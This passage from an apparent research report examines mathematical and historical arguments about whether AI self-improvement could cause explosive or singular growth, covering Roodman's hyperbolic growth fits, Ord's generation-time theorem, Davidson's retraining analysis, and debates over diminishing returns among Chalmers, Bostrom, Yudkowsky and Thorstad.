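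Roodman found the same problem with a different test. He fitted the model to the data before a given date, simulated what would come next, and checked where the actual figure fell among the simulations. The economy in 1820 was larger than in about 95% of the simulations, and those of 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The hyperbola summarizes twelve thousand years of growth well, but it did not predict the speed of the industrial revolution or the steadiness of recent growth.

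### Why the pattern broke

In Kremer's mechanism, extra output leads to extra people. This stopped happening in the second half of the twentieth century. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s, although the world had become far richer. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. This shift to smaller families, called the demographic transition, removed the link from output to population in the feedback loop, but people still had ideas and those ideas still raised output.

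Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that a change in how labour responds to output explains why growth accelerated greatly over the last ten thousand years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. Growth accelerates if labour, capital and technology can all increase with output, but it can become steady once labour no longer responds to output. Roodman reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of growth models. Steady growth is almost impossible when output feeds every input, and economists usually obtain it by assuming that some important input grows at a rate set outside the model.

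This explanation is incomplete. Roodman observes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about 1.7%. If population growth sets the pace of ideas, growth in output per person should have slowed too. This may be partly because other sources of growth filled the gap for a time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) cites a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that population growth supplied only 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth of the past 75 years. The rest came from more education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people doing research. None of these can increase forever, so on this account the steady growth of the last century is temporary.

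### How AI could restore the loop

In *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) described the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of the singularity. He suggested that AI could revive the singularity by letting people use money to create more researchers. Rising wealth no longer leads people to have more children, but it can still pay for more computers. If those computers run AI systems that do the work of human researchers, higher output again increases the number of minds producing ideas.

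Roodman gives an example of an economy that can invest its output in technology as well as in labour, capital and skills. Output is technology multiplied by a bundle of the other inputs, and every quantity starts at 1. In the first generation, investment adds 1 unit each to technology and the bundle, so both rise to 2 and output rises to 4. In the second, investment adds 4 units to each, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. In the third, it reaches 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output has grown by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation. The example optimistically assumes that ideas do not get harder to find.

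Almeida and colleagues are more sceptical. They built three models of AI in research, calibrated them on American data, and found that explosive growth required very particular and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values. In one model, AI makes human researchers more productive, and growth can explode only if the human population is rising. This doesn't contradict Alexander, whose argument requires AI that can replace researchers. If AI only helps them, their number remains the bottleneck. In another model, AI adds to the effective number of researchers, and growth can explode, stay constant or collapse, depending on how hard new ideas are to find. In their paper, published in January 2024, Almeida and colleagues set aside AI with general human-level abilities as science fiction. The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest, but they differ over how completely AI can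 replace researchers and how quickly the supply of easy ideas runs out.

### One curve or a series of growth modes

All of this assumes that growth was hyperbolic before the 1960s. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, disputed this in 2020. He argued that the ancient data are too unreliable to show a hyperbola, and that a single large change around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as one continuous curve.

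Roodman's description of his own sources supports the complaint about the data. Published margins of error for world population are 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the standard reference for early populations, wrote of their figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of income are weaker still. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population, so a curve fitted to his figures partly reflects that assumption. The assumption makes average income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

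Roodman checked how much the errors mattered. When he lowered all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050, and when he raised them, it moved to 2043. These small shifts suggest that guessing too high or too low throughout would not change the result much. The check is less informative about errors that differ from one period to the next, which are the ones that could create or hide an early acceleration.

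The objection to fitting one curve is harder to answer. Slow growth for thousands of years followed by fast growth for two hundred is consistent with either a hyperbola or a single jump. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether growth was already accelerating in the millennia before 1700, the period with the worst data. Roodman's test found large surprises for 1820, 1870 and 1913, as one would expect if the industrial revolution was a real break.

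The economist Robin Hanson developed such an alternative in 2000. According to Roodman, he modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials with different growth rates. Each component is present from the start, but the faster ones begin so small that they take much longer to become visible. They account for the successive waves of growth that came with toolmaking, farming and industry.

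Suppose a farming economy doubles every 1,000 years and contains an industrial sector a billionth of its size that doubles every 20 years. For about four centuries, total growth stays at roughly 0.07% a year, and the industrial sector is too small to notice. Growth then climbs to about 3.5% a year over the next four centuries and stays there. Someone who studied the economy during the climb could easily fit a hyperbola to it and predict an asymptote, even though the growth rate would soon level off.

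Hanson compared how much faster each growth mode was than the last and suggested that the next one could have a doubling time measured in days. A finite number of modes produces no vertical asymptote, because growth settles at the rate of the fastest. But Roodman notes that an endless series of ever-faster modes would produce a singularity, because their durations, like Solomonoff's shrinking intervals, would add up to a finite time. Three past modes are too few to establish whether a fourth is coming, let alone an endless series.

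### What history can support about AI

The historical record is good evidence that the steady growth of the past 150 years is not a law of nature. World output doubled in 19 years at the start of this century, while its earliest doublings probably took millennia. Growth has sped up greatly before, whether along a single curve or in jumps, so there are precedents for a forecast that it will do so again once research is fully automated.

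The evidence for a hyperbola is weaker. World output grew about 46,000-fold in Roodman's series, which is between 15 and 16 doublings, a wide range for a simple curve to fit even approximately. The better-known population fit covers only about four doublings in two thousand years, from about 300 million people in the year 1 to 5 billion in 1987. There is also only one world history to examine. Roodman considered testing his model separately on regions that were isolated before 1500, but the data for Africa and the Americas were too sparse.

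Neither the exponents nor the dates carry over to AI. A value of 1.55 or 2.2 describes how quickly past societies turned people and wealth into useful ideas, and AI research could easily have a different value. The date 2047 comes from a curve fitted to past economic output, so it reflects computers only through their effect on output. Roodman reads the predicted infinity as a sign that the human system is unstable. He considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, but when he added natural resources to one of his simulations, the explosion used them up and the economy collapsed.

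The 1960 forecast's failure may be more useful for thinking about AI than its success. Population growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children, not because food or space ran out, and this broke one link in the feedback loop. No one could have predicted the change from two thousand years of population totals, but someone watching birth rates and family decisions would have seen it decades before the total fell behind the curve. In AI, the corresponding links depend on whether AI systems can replace researchers, whether companies can keep adding computing power, and how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find.

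## How long each round of improvement takes

In equations such as dA/dt = kA^p, improvement is continuous, so even the smallest gain in capability speeds up research immediately. Real AI systems improve in steps. A better training method speeds up research only after someone has trained a model with it, and a better chip design only after a factory has made the chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

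Often this delay makes no practical difference. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, feedback makes the sound louder in jumps about a tenth of a second apart. The jumps come so close together that people often don't notice them, and a continuous equation describes the result well enough. But rounds of AI improvement can take months or years, and Ord shows that their length largely determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

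### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The familiar series of doublings, which take two years, then one, then six months, is a simplified version of the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. He expected it to halve every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones.

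He expressed this in two equations. Let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = 0.173c

The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years as long as c stays at 1. R measures yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that an R of 1 buys as much research capacity, at the starting price, as the entire human community has. Combining the equations gives a growth rate for c that depends on c², so when c is large, it follows the power law with p = 2. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the asymptote by about 17 years.

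Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point, and he did not take this one literally. He least trusted the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, since this had so far required radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. His actual forecast was that the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

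*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to W at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. If computers do the work instead, W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dV/dt = V², in units that make the constants equal to 1, and V has a vertical asymptote.

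Suppose that human researchers would have doubled computer speed every two years. Moravec's continuous equation then puts the asymptote 2.9 years after computers take over the research. The stepwise series puts it at four years, because the computers work at their old speed until each doubling is complete. This delays the asymptote by about 13 months but doesn't prevent it, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

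Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) replaced this law with dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), for any positive n. This is the power law, written so that a curve starting at x = 1 reaches its asymptote at t = n. Moravec said he was surprised that an exponent of only 2 produced a singularity.

According to Ord, Moravec also worked out how much faster each generation of machines has to be for the total time to be finite. If the first round takes 2 years and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, about 12 weeks and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. These rounds also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. The machines would be about 12,000 times as fast after 20 years and about 270 million times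 as fast after 40, which is ordinary exponential growth. The border between the two cases lies at the sequence n log n log(log n)…, as it does in the blow-up condition for continuous laws.

### Ord's singularity theorem

Ord turned this into a general result. Number the rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write Tₙ for the time the nth round takes and Aₙ for the capability at the end of it. Capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if both of these conditions hold:

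- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because it lets infinitely many steps happen in a finite time.
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level as n increases. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If Aₙ never passes some level, capability can't pass it either, even after infinitely many rounds. But if the generation times have a finite total and Aₙ grows without bound, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and capability passes every level before then.

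Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. To put numbers on them, this report assumes that in each case the first round takes one year and capability starts at 1.

In one case, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Capability starts at 1 and rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and the fourth round takes it above 10^619 after just over two years. There is still no vertical asymptote, because the lengths of the rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total.

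In the other case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability is about 3 after four rounds, about 70 after fifty years, and a little over 500 after a hundred years. But the rounds take a finite total time and add an infinite total to capability, as the theorem requires, so capability becomes infinite about seven months later. Anyone living through both histories would find the one without an asymptote far more alarming.

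If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the gains are. When capability A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from 1, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If improvement instead comes in rounds one unit long, each adding A² to A, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is roughly doubly exponential but finite at every date. Capability also stays finite at every date if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

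Ord also considers a continuous equation, to test whether the asymptote disappears only because his first model grows in discrete steps. In this equation, growth at any moment depends on the level of capability a fixed time earlier. It can produce super-exponential growth too, but it cannot produce an asymptote unless the delay shrinks to zero quickly enough.

Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without an asymptote, which occurs in only a narrow range of continuous growth laws, becomes the default once each round of improvement has a minimum length. The mathematics is secure, but its practical importance depends on how short a round can be. A minimum of one second rules out an asymptote as surely as a minimum of one year, but with one-second rounds, growth could follow a hyperbola up to an enormous level before anyone noticed it departing from the curve.

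### Generation time and doubling time

People who track AI progress usually report a doubling time, as they do for the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Doubling time combines how long a round takes with how much it achieves:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(capability after the round / capability before it)

A one-second round that doubles capability therefore has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it.

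The doubling time can fall while the generation time stays the same. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times are 3 months, 6 weeks, 3 weeks and 11 days, halving each time as in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model. By the end of the year capability has risen 32,768-fold. But only four rounds fit into any year, so there is no asymptote, and we could not tell this from the doubling times alone.

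For this reason Ord wants researchers to measure generation times directly. He suggests that regulators could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining, the long initial run on a very large body of data, and for the part of post-training in which the model practises tasks whose answers a program can check.

### A worked example with a minimum round

Suppose the first round takes 12 months, each later round takes 20% less time than the last, and capability doubles in every round. The rounds then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, which add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Capability also grows without limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold and the asymptote is at month 60.

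Now suppose that no round can take less than one month, perhaps because training and testing a new system takes at least that long. The first twelve rounds take as long as before. The thirteenth would have taken 25 days, so it and every later round take one month instead.

| Rounds completed | Capability, as a multiple of the start | Month reached without a minimum | Month reached with a one-month minimum |
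|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 58.3 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| 28 | 268 million | 59.9 | 71.9 |

If every round must take at least a month, capability grows 4,096-fold by month 56 and then doubles every month. This growth is exponential, so it has no vertical asymptote, but it still multiplies capability by 4,096 every year. Capability reaches 268 million times its starting level a year later than it would without the minimum. To stay on the path to the asymptote, the 28th round, which reaches that level, would have to take only 21 hours.

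How short a round can get matters more than the fact that there is a minimum. With a six-month minimum, growth slows to one doubling every six months after month 35, and by month 60 capability has risen only 256-fold instead of 65,536-fold. With a one-week minimum, growth matches the curve with no minimum until capability has risen 262,144-fold, about a month before the asymptote.

The size of the gains affects whether there is an asymptote, but not when it falls. If each round added a fixed amount equal to the starting level, capability would be only 13 times its starting level after twelve rounds, but the asymptote would still fall at month 60 if rounds could keep getting shorter forever. If each gain were instead half the size of the one before, capability would stay below three times its starting level, however many rounds there were.

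### How long real rounds take

AI can improve itself through many loops at once, and some take far longer than others. Ord estimates that designing a better scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory, takes seconds. An AI agent can rewrite a scaffold without changing the model itself. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, he estimates, and designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, takes decades.

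Post-training and chip design probably lie between these extremes. Post-training starts from an existing model, so each round skips the months of pretraining. A new chip design for an existing factory process avoids the wait for new lithography, but somebody still has to manufacture and install the chips before they can help with research.

Ord doubts that the shortest loops are the most promising route to an asymptote, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might make some progress, but the model inside stays the same, and he expects the gains to run out quickly. In terms of his theorem, such loops may nearly meet the Zeno condition but fail the boundlessness condition. The slow loops have more room for improvement, but it is hard to see how anyone could build a new kind of lithography machine in a week, then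 in a day, then in an hour.

Combining a fast loop of scaffold improvements with a slow loop of pretraining does not by itself produce a vertical asymptote. Each new model gives its scaffold more room for improvement, so a burst of rapid gains could follow every training run. But if each burst runs out, capability stays finite until the next model arrives, and the time between models again sets the pace. An asymptote would require either that the fast loop never runs out of gains or that the time between models shrinks towards zero.

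Ord expects AI to shorten all of these loops substantially, but he thinks each will meet some constraint that sets a minimum time. This is his judgement, and he does not estimate any of these minimums.

### Whether retraining blocks the acceleration

Researchers have studied this question most closely for pretraining. If every new generation of AI requires a training run of several months, progress might not be able to accelerate much. Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note. He considered a world in which AI has fully automated AI research and keeps making its own software more efficient.

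Davidson starts from an estimate, which he calls very uncertain, that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company also has to halve its training time, which it can do with one more doubling of efficiency. Normally it would use that doubling to train a more capable model with the same computing power. If it instead trains an equally capable model with half the computing power, the run can take half as long, provided the company can split the work across enough chips. The number of doublings needed therefore rises from about five to about six.

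So training runs keep getting shorter and progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. This figure follows from the power law. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings of efficiency, the feedback exponent p is 1 + 1/5, or 1.2. If it doubles after every six, p is about 1.17. The time to the asymptote is 1/((p−1)g), where g is the initial growth rate, so it rises from 5/g to 6/g.

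Retraining matters more when the feedback is strong. In an aggressive scenario where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, the need to retrain means efficiency must double twice before the pace doubles. This lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5 and puts the asymptote twice as far away.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs still last about as long as they did in early 2025. He assumed that software efficiency would by then be doubling roughly every month, about ten times faster than when he wrote. His results give the number of months until the modelled capability becomes infinite.

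| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Here retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the simpler analysis. Davidson attributes the gap to the length of the first training run. The simpler analysis assumes that automation arrives gradually and that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time research is moving ten times faster. If automation comes as a surprise, the first runs are still long, which slows the explosion.

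Forethought concludes that retraining delays an explosion without blocking it, and that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less. Improvements that need no new pretraining, such as better scaffolds or more efficient ways of running a model, are an exception. If they turn out to be large, progress could be very fast between training runs.

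This answers the claim that retraining prevents acceleration, but not the claim that it prevents an asymptote. In the simpler analysis, training time can keep halving without reaching a minimum. The spreadsheet has no separate training runs. Half of the computing power goes to training one system continuously, and the training makes that system more productive immediately. Both models therefore assume there is no minimum training time, the obstacle that Ord considers decisive. If training a competitive model always took at least two weeks, progress could still accelerate for many rounds, as it does in the worked example, but the dates in the table would no longer mark an asymptote. They would roughly indicate when growth becomes extremely fast, and only if training times stay well above the minimum until then.

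The simpler analysis may exaggerate the delay in another respect, because it assumes that software research stops while a model trains. In practice, researchers keep working during the run. Davidson notes that Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet in which developers must train each new model from scratch, which would match Ord's separate rounds more closely.

### Four phases of an explosion

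If generation times fall a long way and then stop falling, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases:

1. Capability grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time towards machine speed. The growth rate rises throughout this phase, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Research is fully automated, and capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
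4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, so that the whole curve finally looks like a stretched S.

In the worked example, growth is super-exponential for the first 56 months, followed by a fast exponential phase with monthly doublings. Ord thinks an equation with an asymptote could fit the super-exponential phase well, at least while each round is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, such as 10%.

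The return to exponential growth assumes that every round multiplies capability by the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but does not derive it from evidence. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If more capable systems made proportionally larger gains in each round, growth would remain super-exponential even after rounds stopped getting shorter, but it would still have no asymptote.

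The height of the ceiling is just as uncertain, and two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. Ord points out that an explosion could stall well before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, because of the materials chips are made of, the kind of algorithm, a lack of training data or some weakness in the AI that started it. Discussions of the subject sometimes assume that the process stops only at those limits, and so imagine an AI that is practically omniscient.

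Rapid self-improvement can be dangerous even without an asymptote. In Ord's example, research runs ten times faster, but there is no asymptote because generation times fall only once, to a tenth of their old length. A company three months ahead of a rival would still have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace, which could let it take everything. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive. AI safety research, discussion within companies and public understanding would all have less time to keep up. Ord lists possible restrictions, including limits on how much capability may increase each month and compulsory pauses when systems reach set levels.

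## Whether more intelligence makes further gains easier or harder

An intelligence explosion depends on how much each round of improvement achieves as well as how long it takes. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, progress fizzles out, however short the rounds become. Much of this debate predates AI systems that could do research, so it relies on general arguments about intelligence, evolution and the history of science.

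### The proportionality thesis

Good argued that a better designer would build a better machine, but he did not say how much better. Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit. If we measure intelligence on a scale where ratios make sense, his argument is:

1. People will build an AI system more intelligent than any person.
2. If one system is more intelligent than another by some factor, the best successor it can design will be more intelligent, by at least that factor, than the best the other can design.
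3. Each system will use this ability unless something prevents it, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.
4. Enough steps of this size would take AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers calls premise 2 the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. The table shows what happens with and without it. In every case, intelligence starts at 1 and the first successor is 10% more intelligent.

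| Gains in successive generations | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 | 117 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 1.56 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With proportional gains, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. In the middle row, intelligence has no upper limit but takes about 620 generations to double. So growth can be unlimited without proportional gains, but an explosion requires something close to them. The bottom row is Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail.

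The thesis does not cover how long each generation takes. To argue that the generations would follow one another quickly, Chalmers needs a separate premise that AI will run on much faster hardware than brains do. He also requires the thesis to hold for only one type of system and for perhaps 100 generations.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every step to have at least a fixed minimum size. This makes the argument valid, but the objection now applies to the proportionality thesis, which holds only if steps of that size remain available.

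Chalmers gives only brief evidence for the thesis. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not connect intelligence with design ability. Both objections seem right. Chalmers himself regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, and one example from the 1930s and 1940s doesn't show whether returns would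 hold up for fifty generations.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the difficulty of improvement an explicit quantity in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad presents it, Bostrom's model is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

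Suppose AI does the research and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of gain, is constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, I grows at a rate proportional to I² and has a vertical asymptote. More generally, if recalcitrance is proportional to I^q, I grows at a rate proportional to I^(1 − q), so the feedback exponent p is 1 − q. Under this power law, an asymptote requires p > 1, which means recalcitrance must fall as intelligence rises.

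Bostrom's explosive example assumes that recalcitrance is 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level shortly before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. If AI did all the work, the first doubling would take half of the total time, or nine months. The 7.5-month figure fits a model in which people also contribute a constant effort, equal to the AI's own at the start.

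Evidence that improvements are getting harder to find is not enough to rule out an explosion, because the effort available to find them may grow faster than the difficulty. Under constant recalcitrance, each unit of intelligence takes the same effort, so each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last. Growth can still be exponential because the AI's effort doubles too. If each doubling took only 10% more effort than the one before, growth would have a vertical asymptote.

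### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much better an AI gets when it uses its abilities to improve its own hardware or algorithms. He introduces the problem with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Some neutrons emerged after a delay, and without that delay the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

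Yudkowsky uses the reactor to illustrate the question and says he is not arguing by analogy. Even in a bomb, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, with no vertical asymptote, as long as the multiplication factor and the delay between generations stay constant.

His evidence that returns are high comes from the evolution of human intelligence:

1. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains in much the same way throughout the relevant period.
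2. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so its returns did not diminish sharply.
3. Natural selection has no foresight and is a very inefficient designer, so intelligent researchers should be able to do better.
4. AI could reinvest its gains in larger or faster "brains" and better algorithms. People invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to improve their own brains in this way.

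Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving AI will either get stuck at a low level, where its improvements are too small to matter, or start to improve rapidly. He expects few systems to stay between these outcomes for long.

Yudkowsky thinks the gains from steady evolutionary pressure were linear or moderately faster than linear. We can add the assumption that the designer's effort is proportional to its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if intelligence is proportional to the total effort so far. If intelligence is proportional to the square of total effort, p becomes 1.5 and growth has an asymptote. Yudkowsky's reading of evolution is therefore compatible with both exponential growth and an asymptote. He argues for sustained, rapid improvement, which he thinks could take anything from seconds to years, and his argument does not require intelligence to become infinite.

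The historical evidence is also hard to interpret. We have no numerical scale for the intelligence of extinct hominids, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that his comparison of intervals is greatly oversimplified. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger as our ancestors relied more on tools and culture. If so, a fixed amount of selection pressure produced smaller gains than it appears to have.

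The evolutionary record is also subject to a selection effect. Chalmers discusses an objection by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that beings capable of asking about evolution will always find that it produced intelligence on their planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere. Our ancestors' record could likewise look unusually smooth because lineages that got stuck produced nobody to study them. Even a perfect record would end at the human level, so it could support the claim that there was no barrier between apes and people but would be much weaker evidence about returns far beyond people.

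### Whether harder ideas outrun better researchers

Thorstad expects returns to fall because the easiest discoveries are made first. He notes that for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, the United States approved over forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed. He accepts that AI could keep up with a growing body of knowledge more easily than people can, but argues that the shortage of easy discoveries is a feature of the problem, so AI would face it too.

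Thorstad's most relevant example is computer hardware. Bostrom had suggested that if AI doubled in capability every 18 months under constant effort, roughly as hardware and software had done, recalcitrance must have fallen. Thorstad replies that research effort was not constant. According to economists he cites, it took about 18 times as much research to double the number of transistors on a chip in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that hardware gains have become more recalcitrant.

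This corrects Bostrom's history, but the conclusion does not follow under his definition. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the same period. By the end, eighteen times as much effort was adding about three million times as many transistors a year. Each additional transistor therefore took much less effort, even though each doubling took more. If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have far outpaced the growing difficulty of each doubling.

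Thorstad's case is stronger when he argues that intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. If each unit of intelligence takes another doubling of computing power, and each doubling takes more research, then recalcitrance rises.

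Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of this view, in which an AI's return is the logarithm of the work it invests. Suppose it invests 1,000 units of work and gains log(1,000), or about 6.908 units. If it reinvests the gain, its return rises to log(1,006.908), or about 6.915, and another round raises it by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. He calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

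There are two good replies to Thorstad. First, linear growth in a score need not mean linear growth in usefulness. A fixed gain in a chess player's Elo rating multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so when the rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially. Second, research effort depends on the number of researchers as well as their intelligence. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) treats copying as one of the central mechanisms of an explosion. It takes decades to train a human expert, but a company that has trained one expert AI can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Doubling the hardware could then double the research workforce even if no individual system became more intelligent.

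Extra copies may help less than this suggests. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky uses this game to argue that numbers are a poor substitute for ability. He attributes the crowd's inefficiency partly to slow human speech, which AI systems would not have to rely on. But some research tasks have to be done in sequence, and faster communication would not remove that limit.

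François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, made a broader version of the argument in a 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion. He claimed that science progresses only linearly, even though it already improves itself by producing discoveries that provide tools for further discoveries. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Researchers also need longer and longer training and work in increasingly narrow fields.

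In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially, which is a good counterexample to Chollet's claim that no complex self-improving system can do so. But he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, and blamed human bureaucracies. This reply is weak without evidence that bureaucracy explains most of the slowdown. His better argument is that every new human researcher has to learn the field from the beginning, while a copy of an AI system starts with everything the original knows. Chollet's measurement is also doubtful, because physics has no agreed unit of progress and the same discoveries could look linear or exponential depending on the measure.

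### Bottlenecks

Even if ideas remain plentiful, the slowest part of research could hold back the rest. Thorstad gives an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. He expects such obstacles in software, where some algorithms may already perform nearly as well as possible, and in hardware, where better chips require mines, factories and power supplies.

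Chollet thought human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but get no faster computers and cannot run new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster. By the arithmetic in Thorstad's example, about 2% of the work then cannot be sped up. A project that now takes a year would still take about a week, even with infinitely fast thinking.

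Yudkowsky and Thorstad could therefore agree on how bottlenecks work and disagree about how much of the process they cover. A 2% bottleneck would allow an enormous acceleration but rule out a vertical asymptote, unless researchers kept finding ways to shrink it. Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to look for such ways, and notes that a shortage of wheat did not end economic growth in the Middle Ages. That precedent is evidence that people often get around shortages, but it doesn't show that they can keep reducing every delay towards zero.

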